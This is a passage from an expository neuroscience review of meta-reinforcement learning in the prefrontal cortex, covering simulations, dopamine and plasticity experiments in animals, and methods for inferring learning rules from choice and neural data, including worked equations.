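The theory assumes this slow rule and derives only the fast one, which appears in the activity after training. A simulation that matches an animal's fast learning therefore doesn't confirm that dopamine trained the animal's cortex. The equation is also unrealistic as a description of synapses. Dopamine could supply the single number $\delta_t$, but each connection also needs its own gradient, which the model computes by backpropagation through 100 to 300 time steps.

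### Six simulations

Wang and Kurth-Nelson trained networks on tasks from six groups of experiments and froze the weights before testing them.

The first group involved monkeys that chose between two targets by looking at one of them. In the simulated version, a target was more likely to pay the longer the network had ignored it:

$$p = 1 - (1 - p_0)^{\,n+1}$$

where $p_0$ is the target's basic probability and $n$ the number of trials since the network last chose it. With $p_0 = 0.2$, the chance of a reward is 20% at first, 36% after one trial of neglect and 49% after two. A good strategy is to sample both targets, roughly in proportion to what they yield. The monkeys did this, and so did the network, including at values of $p_0$ that its training had left out. Its units also represented the same quantities as the monkeys' prefrontal neurons, such as the last choice, the last reward and the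 current value.

The second simulation tested learning speed. Behrens and colleagues had found that people give recent outcomes more weight when the chances of reward keep changing, and that activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex tracks this volatility. In the network's version, an option's probability of reward stayed at 0.25 or 0.75 for 100 trials and switched between 0.2 and 0.8 every 25 trials for another 100, in either order. Like people, the network learned faster in the volatile half, and about 37% of its units tracked the volatility. Its training episodes had mixed stable and volatile periods, to imitate the experience that people bring to such a task.

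Wang and Kurth-Nelson estimated the network's learning rate from its choices, as in 2016, and found it was orders of magnitude above the outer loop's rate of 0.00005. The size of the gap means little, because the first rate scales changes in expected reward and the second scales changes in connection weights. The more important result is that the rate estimated from choices rose and fell with the task while the outer loop was switched off.

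The third simulation addressed one of the awkward dopamine findings. In each trial, a target appeared on the left or the right and a monkey looked at it. Only one side gave juice at any time, and the sides switched now and then. Suppose the left has been giving juice, and then a look to the left brings none. A learner that keeps separate values for the two sides still expects nothing from the right. If the right target appears next, its expectation drops from, say, 0.5 to 0, an error of $-0.5$. A learner that has inferred that the sides have switched now expects a full reward from the right, so its error is $+0.5$. The monkeys' dopamine neurons followed the second pattern.

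The network's $\delta$ also reflected the inferred value, because the value estimate in $\delta$ comes from the recurrent network, which had learned to track the rewarded side. But the monkeys' dopamine response was weaker when they had only inferred the new value than when they had experienced it, and the simulated signal didn't show this difference. Recordings from another brain region in the same task came closer to the simulation.

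The fourth was the two-step task, in which the 2016 version of the network had already behaved like a planner. Rats and people usually do too, and brain imaging had found signals in the human striatum that resembled a planner's prediction errors. In the simulation, a planner's prediction errors explained 89% of the variance in the network's $\delta$, and a habit learner's explained almost none. Model-free training had therefore produced a signal that looks model-based. But a running count of the evidence is enough to produce planner-like choices in this task, so the match doesn't show that either the network or the animals plan.

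In the fifth simulation, Wang and Kurth-Nelson used a version of Harlow's experiment, in which monkeys saw each new pair of objects six times. The monkeys were slow to find the rewarded object at first, but after a few hundred pairs they needed only one trial. The network's accuracy curves went through similar stages. However, the published curves average only the 14 networks out of 50 that reached top performance. They also match about 300 pairs for the monkeys to seven stages of the network's training, so they compare the shape of the improvement but not the amount of practice it took.

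The last simulation concerned rats choosing between a lever that always gave a small reward and one that sometimes gave a large one. When experimenters blocked dopamine as the large reward arrived, the rats chose that lever less often. When they triggered dopamine after that lever gave no reward, the rats chose it more often. The usual explanation is that these interventions changed synapses. Wang and Kurth-Nelson built a variant of their network that received the reward prediction error $\delta$ as an input in place of the reward, and raised or lowered this input. The network's choices shifted in the same directions as the rats', although its weights were frozen. Dopamine could therefore have a second role, carrying information about recent rewards into the prefrontal network.

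### What a match can show

Wang and Kurth-Nelson write that they were looking for "robust qualitative effects" rather than fits that depend on particular parameter values. They chose settings that seemed sensible in advance and adjusted them only to make the network learn its task reliably. In one way this makes the matches more impressive, because nobody tuned the network to learn faster in volatile periods or to produce a dopamine-like response to an unseen reversal, and nearly the same design handled all six cases. The simulations show that the three premises are enough to produce these effects.

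They don't show that the premises are necessary. A well-trained network approaches the ideal learner for its tasks, so an animal that is also close to ideal will behave like the network whatever mechanism it uses. Comparing broad patterns also can't show which of two theories better predicts the animal's individual choices, and Wang and Kurth-Nelson didn't make that comparison.

A match between network and animal behaviour can still help to explain why an ability exists. In *Primate-like perceptual decision making emerges through deep recurrent reinforcement learning*, Wispinski, Stone and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent networks to judge noisy stimuli for reward. The networks learned to trade speed for accuracy and to change their minds when new information arrived, as primates do. This supports the idea that such abilities arise because they earn more reward when stimuli are noisy,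 but it doesn't show how a primate acquires them.

In a summary for general readers, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) claim more than the simulations support. They describe the work as demonstrating that the key ingredients of meta-reinforcement learning "also exist in the brain". Those ingredients were assumptions of the simulations, so the evidence for them has to come from animals.

### Values in synapses or in activity?

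Two models of the same behaviour give the clearest sign that matching an animal's behaviour can't settle the mechanism. *Brain mechanism of foraging* (Pereira-Obilinovic, Hou and colleagues, 2024) studies a task in which mice lick left or right for water while the payoffs change. Both of its models update $Q$, the value of the chosen side, almost as the simple reward-prediction-error rule does.

In the synaptic model, $Q$ depends on the strength of connections, which change by $\Delta w = \eta\,\delta\,x\,y$, Hebb's rule multiplied by a reward prediction error $\delta$. In the neural integrator model, the connections stay fixed and $Q$ is a level of activity that the network holds steady between trials and each prediction error pushes up or down. Both models matched the proportion of choices to the payoffs. Both also showed value signals that persisted between trials, like those recorded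 in mice. Simplified versions of both fitted mouse behaviour about as well as standard models do.

If an experimenter briefly disturbs the activity between trials, the synaptic model returns to its earlier values because its connections still store them, but the integrator's stored value can change permanently. Disturbing only the 10% of neurons that encoded value most strongly produced 83% of the change caused by disturbing all of them. The integrator also needs finely balanced connections. If activity leaks away at 10% a second, only about a third of a stored value is left after ten seconds.

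Pereira-Obilinovic and colleagues consider the synaptic model the more robust candidate. The integrator also needs a separate prediction error for each action, sent to the right pattern of neurons, and they know of no evidence that dopamine works this way. But they designed this integrator by hand and kept it mostly linear. They acknowledge that stronger nonlinearities might make it more robust, and a meta-trained network could have learned such a solution.

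### Blocking plasticity in mice

If the 2018 theory is right, blocking synaptic change should prevent an animal from becoming a good learner but should not stop an expert from learning within a session. *Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex* (Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues, 2023) tested this in the orbitofrontal cortex of mice, a prefrontal area just above the eyes. The mice licked left or right for water. One side was more likely to receive a new reward, with a probability of 0.6 against 0.1, for example, and the probabilities changed every 60 to 80 trials. Over weeks of training, the mice learned to follow recent rewards.

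Hattori and colleagues blocked plasticity with a light-activated inhibitor of CaMKII, an enzyme that synapses need for lasting increases in strength. The inhibitor prevents new strengthening but leaves earlier changes in place. They switched it on for three seconds after every choice throughout 30 sessions. The five treated mice were slower to learn to use reward history than five littermates without the inhibitor. The same treatment had no detectable effect on another five mice that were already experts when it began. When Hattori and colleagues instead silenced the area's activity in experts before about 13% of choices, past rewards almost stopped influencing those choices, and the mice fell back on a fixed preference for one side.

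This is much better evidence than a resemblance between curves, because it separates the two timescales by intervention. It also counts against the idea that CaMKII-dependent synapses in the orbitofrontal cortex store trial-by-trial values, though other forms of plasticity could still contribute. However, the activity account has difficulty explaining why the influence of past rewards largely returned on the trials after a silenced one. If activity in this area had been the only record of recent rewards, silencing it should have erased the record. Something else presumably preserved that information, and Hattori and colleagues suggest that other regions help to maintain values.

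They also trained recurrent networks on the same task. These networks used ordinary units without an LSTM's gates, which supports Wang and Kurth-Nelson's claim that the effect needs only recurrence. But the mice and the networks learned different rules. An uncollected reward stayed available in this task, so trying the neglected side from time to time earned more reward. The networks therefore learned to alternate, and the mice did not. A theory that predicts an animal will learn the best rule for a task would have been wrong about this part of the mice's behaviour.

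The role of the orbitofrontal cortex is also in dispute. *Value representations in the rodent orbitofrontal cortex drive learning, not choice* (Miller, Botvinick and Brody, 2022) draws the conclusion in its title from experiments on rats, and Botvinick also helped develop the 2018 theory. In Hattori's mice, however, silencing the area just before a choice weakened the influence of past rewards on that choice. The two results may not conflict, because the species and tasks differ, but they make it hard to assign the area a single role in the theory.

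### A reward that means "leave"

In *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026) recorded from the medial prefrontal cortex while four rats learned a more unusual rule. The rats foraged in a maze with three patches, each containing two reward ports. They first learned which patches gave the most reward under stable conditions. Then the researchers introduced depletion. If a rat stayed in a patch, a port's chance of giving a reward fell by 80% on the next visit, for example from 0.8 to 0.16, and the chance recovered only when the rat went to another patch.

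In the simple reward-prediction-error rule, an unexpected reward always makes an option look better. After several days, however, the rats often left a patch straight after a reward. Some visited a poor patch once and then returned to the rich one, even if the poor one had just given a reward. Fitting a different learning rate could not reproduce this, because the direction of the update had changed.

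Neural activity changed in parallel. Sun and colleagues decoded a signal from the neurons for how attractive it was to switch patches. On the first day, a reward lowered this signal, but by days five to seven the signal rose even after a reward. In three of the four rats, it also came to drop sharply when the animal re-entered a patch it had depleted earlier, before the animal found out whether a port would give a reward. The average strength with which individual neurons encoded value stayed about the same, so the change was in how the population's activity evolved. One would expect this if slow learning had reshaped a fast algorithm in the network. But Sun and colleagues didn't examine synapses and could not tell whether the changes originated in this area or reached it from elsewhere.

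### Reusing an old pattern

Animals might also learn faster with practice without acquiring a new learning algorithm. In psychology, a schema is a structure of knowledge that a learner can apply to new cases. Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Domain-specific schema reuse supports flexible learning to learn in the primate brain*, taught three macaques which of two buttons to press for each new image. The macaques generally needed fewer trials to learn later sets of images, but more to reverse a learned pairing.

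Tian and colleagues recorded from the premotor cortex, which prepares movements. A decoder trained to read the monkey's decision during the first set of images also worked on later sets, but a decoder for the images failed when the first set came back. The monkeys apparently kept one pattern of activity for each decision and connected new images to it, and greater reuse was associated with faster learning. In *Persistent representation of a prior schema in the orbitofrontal cortex facilitates learning*, Maor, Atwell and colleagues (2026) also found that rats learned later problems in an odour task faster, and that their orbitofrontal activity adapted more quickly to the task's rules.

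A schema could speed up learning even if synapses kept changing by the same rule on every new problem, because less would need to change. That would make the animal more like MAML, which learns a good starting point, than like RL². A brain could use both. Since either could make learning faster with practice, Harlow's original observation of that effect is not by itself evidence for the 2018 theory.

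### Does dopamine train the prefrontal cortex?

The most direct challenge concerns the slow rule. In *Dopamine-independent effect of rewards on choices through hidden-state inference*, Blanco-Pozo, Akam and Walton (2024) trained mice on a two-step task. As in the third simulation, dopamine reflected inferred value. A reward at one port lowered the dopamine response if the mouse reached the other port on the next trial.

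They then stimulated dopamine neurons when a mouse found out whether it had won. Real rewards strongly influenced the next choice, but this stimulation had no detectable effect. The data were about 21 times more likely if the stimulation did nothing than if it acted like a reward. Inhibiting the neurons had no effect either. Both manipulations worked in other settings, and stimulation right after the first choice made the mice more likely to repeat it.

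This fits the 2018 theory's main claim, that a trained animal learns from trial to trial through neural activity rather than dopamine-driven changes to synapses. It is harder to reconcile with the proposal that dopamine also signals rewards to the prefrontal network, because stimulation at the outcome should then have changed the next choice. The rats with two levers did respond to such manipulation, but they had only one action to credit, so ordinary reinforcement of the last action could explain their behaviour. In the two-step task, the last action before the outcome is a poke at the reward port, and reinforcing it doesn't favour left or right on the next trial.

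Blanco-Pozo and colleagues reproduced their results with a network that differs from the 2018 model in how the cortex learns. Their recurrent "cortex" predicts the next observation $o_{t+1}$, and its weights change to reduce the mismatch $D$ with the prediction $\hat o_{t+1}$:

$$\Delta\phi \propto -\nabla_\phi D(o_{t+1},\, \hat o_{t+1})$$

This rule does not use $\delta$. Dopamine trains only a separate network, which represents the basal ganglia (the group of structures that includes the striatum) and learns what to do given the cortex's activity. After training, with all weights fixed, this model also makes planner-like choices and infers values. Two different slow rules can therefore produce much the same fast learner. Wang and Kurth-Nelson had modelled the cortex and striatum as one network, and they proposed a more detailed model of the circuit as future work.

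Other results suggest that the inference does not depend on the prefrontal cortex alone. *Hidden state inference requires abstract contextual representations in ventral hippocampus* reports that mice need part of the hippocampus, which is best known for its role in memory, to infer which state a two-choice task is in. Devitt reports in *Brain's Hidden Inference Engine Revealed* that trained rats could no longer tell hidden states apart when researchers disrupted the orbitofrontal cortex.

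The null result with dopamine does not hold for every kind of decision. Kingsbury, May and Uchida (2026), in *Dopaminergic reward signals shape foraging decisions through learned value expectations*, studied mice deciding whether to stay at a source of water or leave. They found a temporal-difference error in striatal dopamine, manipulated the dopamine to create artificial reward signals, and concluded that such signals shape these decisions.

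None of this shows which rule changes prefrontal synapses. *IP$^{2}$-RSNN* (2025), which proposes a model of learning to learn in spiking neurons, reviews the evidence for meta-learning in the prefrontal cortex and describes the synaptic mechanisms as still unclear. In 2018, Wang and Kurth-Nelson suggested disrupting brief dopamine signals while animals first learn a family of tasks, to see whether planner-like behaviour still emerges. Hattori's group blocked plasticity without manipulating dopamine, and Blanco-Pozo's manipulated dopamine only in mice that were already highly trained. Behaviour alone would not be enough for this test, because the rival model also needs dopamine to learn which actions to take, so an experimenter would also have to record from the cortex. If prediction trains the cortex, its activity should come to track the hidden state of the task even while dopamine is disrupted.

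## How is a learning rule inferred from an animal's data?

Wang and Kurth-Nelson compared broad patterns, such as whether networks and animals both learn faster when payoffs change often. To find out which rule an animal uses, researchers can instead fit candidate rules to records of its individual choices or neural activity. They write down a rule with adjustable numbers $\phi$ and let a simulated learner apply it to the stimuli the animal received. Then they adjust $\phi$ until the simulated learner's choices or activity match the animal's as closely as possible.

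Many of these fits use the same two loops as a learned optimiser and differ only in the outer objective, which measures mismatch with the data instead of performance.

A learning rule can describe changes in behaviour or in synapses. A behavioural rule updates policy weights, the numbers that measure how strongly each stimulus or bias drives an animal's choice. It can be fitted to choices alone, but a policy weight need not correspond to anything specific in the brain. A plasticity rule updates synapses, so fitting it also requires a model of the circuit.

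### Policy weights that change at every trial

Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2020), in *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making*, worked mainly with data from the International Brain Laboratory, a collaboration that trains mice in many laboratories on the same task. A striped pattern appears on the left or right of a screen. The mouse turns a wheel to report the side and gets water if it is correct. The pattern's contrast varies, so some trials are much harder than others.

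Their model gives the probability of a rightward choice as

$$p_R = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w_{\text{bias}} + w_{\text{stim}}\, s)}}$$

where $s$ is the contrast, with a plus sign for patterns on the right and a minus sign for patterns on the left. A mouse that ignores the screen has a stimulus weight of zero. As it learns the task, that weight rises and the bias weight should shrink towards zero.

After each trial, each weight changes by a learning term plus random noise:

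$$\Delta w_k = v_k + \eta_k, \qquad \eta_k \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma_k^2)$$

Any learning rule can supply $v_k$. Ashwood and colleagues used versions of REINFORCE, a standard rule for adjusting a policy:

$$v_k = \alpha_k\, r\, \epsilon\,(1-p)\,x_k$$

Here $r$ is 1 after a correct choice and 0 after an error, $p$ is the probability the model gave to the mouse's choice, and $\epsilon$ is $+1$ for a right turn and $-1$ for a left turn. The input $x_k$ is 1 for the bias weight and $s$ for the stimulus weight. The equation is the policy update in Wang and Kurth-Nelson's slow rule, with the reward $r$ in place of the reward prediction error.

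Suppose a mouse has a bias weight of 0.2, a stimulus weight of 0.4 and a learning rate of 0.1, and a pattern at half the full contrast appears on the right. The mouse turns right with probability 0.6. If it does, the bias weight rises by 0.04 and the stimulus weight by 0.02. If it turns left, it gets no water and neither weight changes.

Nobody can observe these weights, so Ashwood and colleagues inferred their whole path over thousands of trials. They looked for the path that maximises

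$$\sum_t \log P(\text{choice}_t \mid w_t)\; -\; \sum_t \sum_k \frac{(\Delta w_{t,k} - v_{t,k})^2}{2\sigma_k^2}$$

The first sum is the log-likelihood, which is higher when the model gives more probability to the choices the mouse made. The second penalises every departure from the learning rule. When $\sigma_k$ is large, departures are only weakly penalised and the path can follow almost any change in behaviour, but when it is small the path has to follow the rule. An outer loop set the noise levels and learning rates, using an approximation to the total probability of the data over all possible paths.

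They then compared four versions of the model:

- no learning, so that noise accounts for every change
- REINFORCE with one learning rate for both weights
- REINFORCE with a separate learning rate for each weight
- REINFORCE with separate learning rates and a baseline $\beta_k$ for each weight, which replaces $r$ by $r - \beta_k$

A version with more adjustable numbers will usually fit better even if the extra ones mean nothing. Ashwood and colleagues therefore used the Akaike information criterion,

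$$\text{AIC} = 2n - 2\log \hat L$$

where $n$ is how many numbers the fit can adjust and $\hat L$ is the likelihood at the best fit. Lower is better, so an additional number has to raise the log-likelihood by more than 1 to be worth including.

### What mice and rats showed

The data covered 6,000 trials from each of 13 mice, which improved from chance to more than 70% correct over those trials. For most mice, separate learning rates fit the data considerably better than a single rate or no learning. In the version with baselines, every mouse had a higher learning rate for the bias weight than for the stimulus weight, so its preference for one side changed quickly while its use of the stimulus grew slowly.

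Separate learning rates mean that a mouse doesn't follow the steepest path towards more reward. They alone don't make its learning counterproductive, since Adam also gives each parameter its own step size and still reduces the loss.

The baselines are stranger, because many of the fitted values were below 0 or above 1. With a baseline of $-0.2$, an unrewarded choice counts as a small success, because $0 - (-0.2) = 0.2$, so the mouse becomes more likely to repeat its error. With a baseline of 1.2, a rewarded choice counts as a small failure.

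Ashwood and colleagues also measured how much of each inferred update lay along the direction that the rule prescribed. The average was 30% for REINFORCE with a single learning rate and 92% for the version with baselines. These percentages don't measure how correct each rule is, because even a correct rule can score well below 100%. When they simulated a mouse that followed REINFORCE plus noise, the correct rule accounted for only 53% of the updates, because noise produced much of the change. With two weights, steps in random directions would score 50%. Plain REINFORCE prescribes no change after an error, so it can't explain any movement on those trials, which may be why it scored only 30%. The method also uses the rule being tested to help infer the updates.

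Their conclusion that mice do not update in the direction that maximises expected reward needs a qualification too. It is true of single trials, but a constant baseline makes no difference on average. In the example above, a baseline of $-0.2$ on the stimulus weight raises the increase after a correct choice from 0.02 to 0.024, and an error now lowers the weight by 0.006. The mouse is correct 60% of the time, so the average change is

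$$0.6 \times 0.024 - 0.4 \times 0.006 = 0.012$$

which is exactly what it would be without the baseline, $0.6 \times 0.02$. This holds for any baseline, because its effects after right and left turns cancel once each is weighted by its probability. A mouse with a negative baseline therefore repeats its errors and learns more erratically, but according to the model it still tends to improve.

The second dataset came from 19 rats that heard two tones separated by a delay and had to report which was louder. The model had three policy weights, one for the bias and one for each tone. Again, the versions without baselines could not explain the changes from trial to trial, and the version with baselines explained most of them.

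Ashwood and colleagues also tested two other rules on the mouse data. One averages the REINFORCE update over both possible choices, and the other learns from every trial as though the mouse had been shown the correct answer. REINFORCE with baselines fitted more mice than either, but the best rule varied considerably between animals.

The biggest gap in this evidence is that so few candidate rules were tested. Several reviewers objected, in NeurIPS's published reviews of *Inferring learning rules from animal decision-making* (2020), that the paper tested only relatives of REINFORCE. They wanted a comparison with rules that learn values from reward prediction errors, which are more common in models of animal behaviour. One also pointed out that the paper compared the rules with each other but did not show how well the best one predicted data left out of the fit.

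Geadah and Pillow have since made the first comparison in *Inferring learning rules during de novo task learning* (2025). They fitted rules to individual mice learning a perceptual task, and rules similar to REINFORCE described the learning better than classical temporal-difference rules did. They again found negative baselines, and the learning rates differed between the two sides. These rates also changed during training, so a rule with fixed constants can only approximate a mouse's learning.

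### A network in place of the formula

If the best rule is not on the list, comparing the candidates will not find it. Liu, Geadah and Pillow (2025), in *Flexible inference for animal learning rules using neural networks*, therefore kept the model of choice and replaced the formula for the update with a neural network:

$$\Delta w_t = f_\phi(w_t,\, x_t,\, y_t,\, r_t)$$

Here $w_t$ contains both policy weights, $x_t$ the inputs, $y_t$ the choice and $r_t$ the reward. The network has two hidden layers of 32 units. It can represent REINFORCE, with or without baselines, along with a vast number of rules that nobody has named. However, it has no memory of earlier trials except through the weights $w_t$. A second version adds memory in the form of a recurrent network with activity $h_t$:

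$$h_t = g_\phi(h_{t-1},\, w_t,\, x_t,\, y_t,\, r_t), \qquad \Delta w_t = f_\phi(h_t)$$

To fit either version, Liu and colleagues start from an estimate of the initial policy weights and go through the trials in order. At each trial the current weights give a probability $p_t$ of a right turn, and the network then updates the weights using the choice and reward that the mouse actually had. With $y_t = 1$ for a right turn and 0 for a left turn, the loss over all trials is

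$$L(\phi) = -\sum_t \big[\, y_t \log p_t + (1-y_t)\log(1-p_t)\, \big]$$

This is the negative log-likelihood of the choices. If the model gives a right turn a probability of 0.8, the loss for that trial is 0.22 when the mouse turns right and 1.61 when it turns left. Backpropagation then computes how to change $\phi$ to lower the total loss. The model omits Ashwood's noise term, so any change in the mouse's behaviour that the network doesn't capture is left unexplained.

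Liu and colleagues first tested whether the method could recover a known rule from simulated animals. When the animals used REINFORCE, the fitted network reproduced the rule's main properties. Updates grew with the contrast of the stimulus, shrank as the stimulus weight rose, and were larger after correct choices than after errors. The estimates improved as the number of simulated animals grew from 10 to 1,000, with 500 trials each.

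The recurrent version had a harder test. Liu and colleagues simulated animals whose updates depended on a sum over recent trials:

$$\Delta w_t \propto r_t \sum_{s=0}^{10} \epsilon_{t-s}\,(1-p_{t-s})\,x_{t-s}$$

Each recent correct choice adds to the sum and each error subtracts from it, so these animals learn more after a run of successes. The recurrent network recovered this dependence, but the network without memory did not.

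Other simulations showed what can make the recovered updates less accurate. Overestimating the initial stimulus weight by 2 made the error in the updates almost twelve times as large. The error tripled when random noise in the simulated animals' learning increased from a quarter of the learning rate to the full learning rate. Real mice probably have such noise, and Liu and colleagues list its absence from their model as a limitation. The error rose by 62% when the simulated animals multiplied their inputs but the fit assumed that they added them.

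### Predicting mice that the model had not seen

Liu and colleagues then used 12 mice from the dataset that Ashwood and colleagues had prepared, with 10,000 trials each. They fitted the rule to some of the mice and predicted the choices of the others. This is the test on new data that the reviewers had found missing in 2020. The last column of the table converts each log-likelihood into the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the choices the mice made. Guessing would score 50%.

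| Model | Log-likelihood on held-out mice | Probability per choice |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE, negative baselines forbidden | −68,532 | 56.5% |
| REINFORCE | −60,576 | 60.4% |
| Recurrent network that predicts choices directly | −60,564 | 60.4% |
| REINFORCE with previous trial as an input | −60,504 | 60.4% |
| Learned rule without memory | −60,360 | 60.5% |
| Learned rule without memory, previous trial as an input | −60,168 | 60.6% |
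| Learned rule with memory | −59,892 | 60.7% |

The learned rules predicted the mice's choices better than the standard ones did, and the differences were statistically reliable across mice. The learned rules also beat REINFORCE when Liu and colleagues trained on roughly the first 5,500 trials and predicted the next 500. The version with memory again came first, but the recurrent network that predicts choices directly did better than the basic learned rule without memory. However, the best learned rule gave the mice's choices a probability only 0.3 percentage points higher than REINFORCE did. Allowing the baseline in REINFORCE to be negative improved the log-likelihood nearly twelve times as much as replacing REINFORCE with the best network, so the formula with a negative baseline already predicted choices almost as well as anything the network found.

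(Most of the remaining uncertainty may come from the mice themselves. If a mouse turns right 60% of the time in some situation, no model can predict its individual turns there with much confidence.)

The network is more useful for finding what the formula leaves out. Liu and colleagues fixed the policy weights and examined how the learned update depended on everything else. Errors again moved the stimulus weight in the wrong direction, and mice learned differently from the two sides. In the version with memory, updates were also larger after a run of rewarded trials than after unrewarded ones, and the difference grew as the run was extended from one trial to four. Trials almost 30 back still had weaker effects. REINFORCE has no such dependence on past trials, since its update depends only on the present trial and weights.

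Liu and colleagues fitted a single rule to all the mice. Because faster learners have more rewarded trials behind them, the apparent dependence on past rewards might only reflect differences between mice. To check this, they simulated a mixed group of fast and slow learners with no memory, and the recurrent network did not consistently show that dependence. In another simulated mixture, the fit recovered a rule halfway between those of the two groups, so the rule found for the 12 mice could be an average that no individual mouse follows exactly.

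Changes in attention are harder to exclude. A mouse that is paying attention will get several trials right in a row, and it may also learn more from the next one or respond more to the stimulus for a while. Either effect would look like a larger update after a run of rewards. Ashwood and colleagues noted that an animal's internal state affects its decisions and that their model ignores this. Liu and colleagues kept the same model of choice. Liu and colleagues suggest that the negative baseline, too, might come from a tendency to repeat choices, from forgetting, or from a mismatch between the model and the mice.

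Repeated fits gave similar likelihoods but somewhat different update functions. The negative baseline, the difference between sides and the effect of past rewards appeared in every fit. Whether choices alone could ever single out one rule is a question of identifiability.

### From choices to synapses

Mehta, Tyulmankov and colleagues (2024), in *Model-based inference of synaptic plasticity rules*, fitted rules for individual connections. In their basic model, receiving neuron $i$ sums its inputs $x_j$, each multiplied by the strength $w_{ij}$ of its connection, and passes the sum through a sigmoid to give its activity $y_i$. Each connection then changes by

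$$\Delta w_{ij} = g_\phi(x_j,\, y_i,\, w_{ij},\, r)$$

The function $g_\phi$ takes as input the activity on both sides of a synapse, the synapse's current strength, and a reward signal $r$ that is the same for all synapses. The same function applies at every synapse, so the number of parameters in the rule doesn't grow with the size of the circuit. Andrychowicz and colleagues shared their small network across all the optimisee's parameters for the same reason.

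Mehta and colleagues tried two forms for $g_\phi$. One is a small neural network. The other is a truncated Taylor series, a sum of products of powers with one adjustable coefficient for each:

$$g_\phi = \sum_{a,b,c=0}^{2} \phi_{abc}\; x_j^{\,a}\; y_i^{\,b}\; w_{ij}^{\,c}$$

The series has 27 coefficients without reward, and including powers of the reward $r$ brings the number to 81. It can represent fewer rules than a network can, but its coefficients are much easier to interpret. In Hebb's rule, for example, $\phi_{110}$ is positive and all the other coefficients are zero.

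The fit starts from some initial connection strengths and feeds the model the same inputs as the animal. The model produces a whole trajectory of activity, with the connections changing at every step. A fixed readout turns this activity into whatever the experimenter can observe, $m_t$, such as the activity of the recorded neurons or the probability of a choice. The loss is the average mismatch with the observations $o_t$:

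$$L(\phi) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell(m_t,\, o_t)$$

For recorded activity, $\ell$ is the squared difference $(o_t - m_t)^2$. For choices, it is the negative log-likelihood that Liu and colleagues used. Backpropagation through the whole trajectory gives the derivative with respect to $\phi$, as it does for a learned optimiser.

### Recovering Oja's rule

To test the method on a known case, Mehta and colleagues simulated a network that learned by Oja's rule, which Erkki Oja proposed in 1982:

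$$\Delta w = x\,y - y^2\, w$$

The first term of Oja's rule is Hebb's rule. The second weakens the connection in proportion to its strength, and more so when the receiving neuron is very active. This prevents the connection from growing without limit. In the Taylor series, Oja's rule has $\phi_{110} = 1$ and $\phi_{021} = -1$, and the other 25 coefficients are zero.

A single synapse shows how activity alone can reveal the second term. Suppose the input is always 1 and the strength starts at 0.5, so the receiving neuron's activity is 0.622. Hebb's rule would raise the strength by 0.622, to 1.122, while Oja's would raise it by 0.429, to 0.929. At the next step the activity would be 0.754 under Hebb's rule and 0.717 under Oja's. An experimenter who records only the activity can see this difference. It keeps growing, because the activity approaches 1 under Hebb's rule but settles at about 0.78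 under Oja's, where the two terms cancel. If the data come from Oja's rule and the fit starts with Hebb's, the loss will fall as $\phi_{021}$ becomes negative.

In the full simulation, the two coefficients approached 1 and $-1$ during fitting, and the others went to zero. The simulated connections came to match the true ones, although the fit used only neural activity. Accuracy remained high when Mehta and colleagues recorded only half the neurons. It fell as they added noise, and when the recordings were both noisy and sparse, the fit no longer found the right coefficients. The fitted model also had exactly the same architecture as the network that produced the data, which would rarely be true of a real brain.

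Recovering a rule from choices is harder. Mehta and colleagues simulated an animal that made 240 choices to accept or reject a stimulus. Its connections changed in proportion to the input times the difference between the reward and its recent average. The fit identified the right term but underestimated its coefficient. Longer records improved predictions of the animal's choices but did not reliably improve estimates of its connections. When the number of trials rose from 30 to 1,920, the share of deviance (a measure of prediction error for choices) that the model explained rose from 40% to 80%, but the $R^2$ between its connections and the true ones fell from 0.79 to 0.64. Mehta and colleagues suspect overfitting. For a more complicated rule, the fitted network also explained 80% of the deviance, but the $R^2$ for its connections was only 0.27.

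### Flies choosing between odours

Mehta and colleagues applied the method to data on fruit flies from an earlier study by Rajagopalan, Darshan and colleagues (2023), *Reward expectations direct learning and drive operant matching in Drosophila*. A fly starts in one arm of a small Y-shaped arena, in clean air. Each of the other two arms contains a different odour. If the fly walks to the end of one of them, it may receive a reward, a flash of light that activates its sugar-sensing neurons. The fly never gets full, so it can make hundreds of choices. Eighteen flies made 240 choices each, and the chances of reward changed after every 80.

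Researchers know far more about the relevant circuit in flies than in mice. Cells that respond to particular odours connect to output neurons in a structure called the mushroom body, and dopamine changes the strength of these connections. When Rajagopalan and colleagues removed a dopamine receptor from the odour cells, the flies showed no detectable learning. Researchers who fit a plasticity rule to fly behaviour therefore know which synapses it could describe.

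The flies roughly followed the matching law, dividing their choices between the odours in proportion to the rewards each had brought. Theorists had shown that a learner will match in this way if its synapses change with the covariance between neural activity and reward. One such rule is

$$\Delta w \propto x\,\big(R - \mathbb{E}[R]\big)$$

where $x$ is the activity of the odour cells, $R$ is the reward and $\mathbb{E}[R]$ is the reward the fly has come to expect, a running average of recent rewards. (In the mushroom body, reward weakens the connections, and weaker connections make the fly more likely to accept an odour. This reverses the sign but not the argument.) The difference in brackets is a reward prediction error.

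To find out whether the flies used such a rule, Rajagopalan and colleagues wrote the change in a connection as a sum of four terms:

$$\Delta w = \phi_0 + \phi_1\, x + \phi_2\, r + \phi_3\, x\,r$$

They tried this with $r$ as the plain reward and as the reward minus its expected value. The experimenter knows everything on the right-hand side except the coefficients. The strength of a connection at any trial is its initial strength plus all the changes so far, so it is a sum of known quantities multiplied by unknown coefficients. Standard logistic regression can estimate these coefficients directly from the flies' decisions to accept or reject an odour, without backpropagating through a simulation.

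The rule with reward expectation predicted the flies' behaviour better than the rule with plain reward (p = 0.0018), and the product term had the largest coefficient. The plain-reward rule fitted some individual flies better, mostly those that matched less closely.

Rajagopalan and colleagues then tested the idea by replacing the sugar signal with direct activation of the dopamine neurons that signal reward. If the fly normally subtracts the expected reward before these neurons fire, direct activation should bypass the subtraction and leave the fly with the plain rule. Their simulations predicted that these flies would choose an odour only about 75% of the time even when it was always rewarded, and would show no preference between odours rewarded 80% and 20% of the time. The flies behaved very much like this, while flies that received the sugar signal learned both preferences. The experiment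 was small, with eight dopamine-activated flies in each condition, but it tested a specific prediction that the fitted rule had made possible.

### A term for forgetting

The regression cannot include a term that depends on the strength of the connection itself. Suppose a connection loses a fraction $\lambda$ of its strength at every trial:

$$w_{t+1} = (1-\lambda)\,w_t + \phi_3\, x_t\, r_t$$

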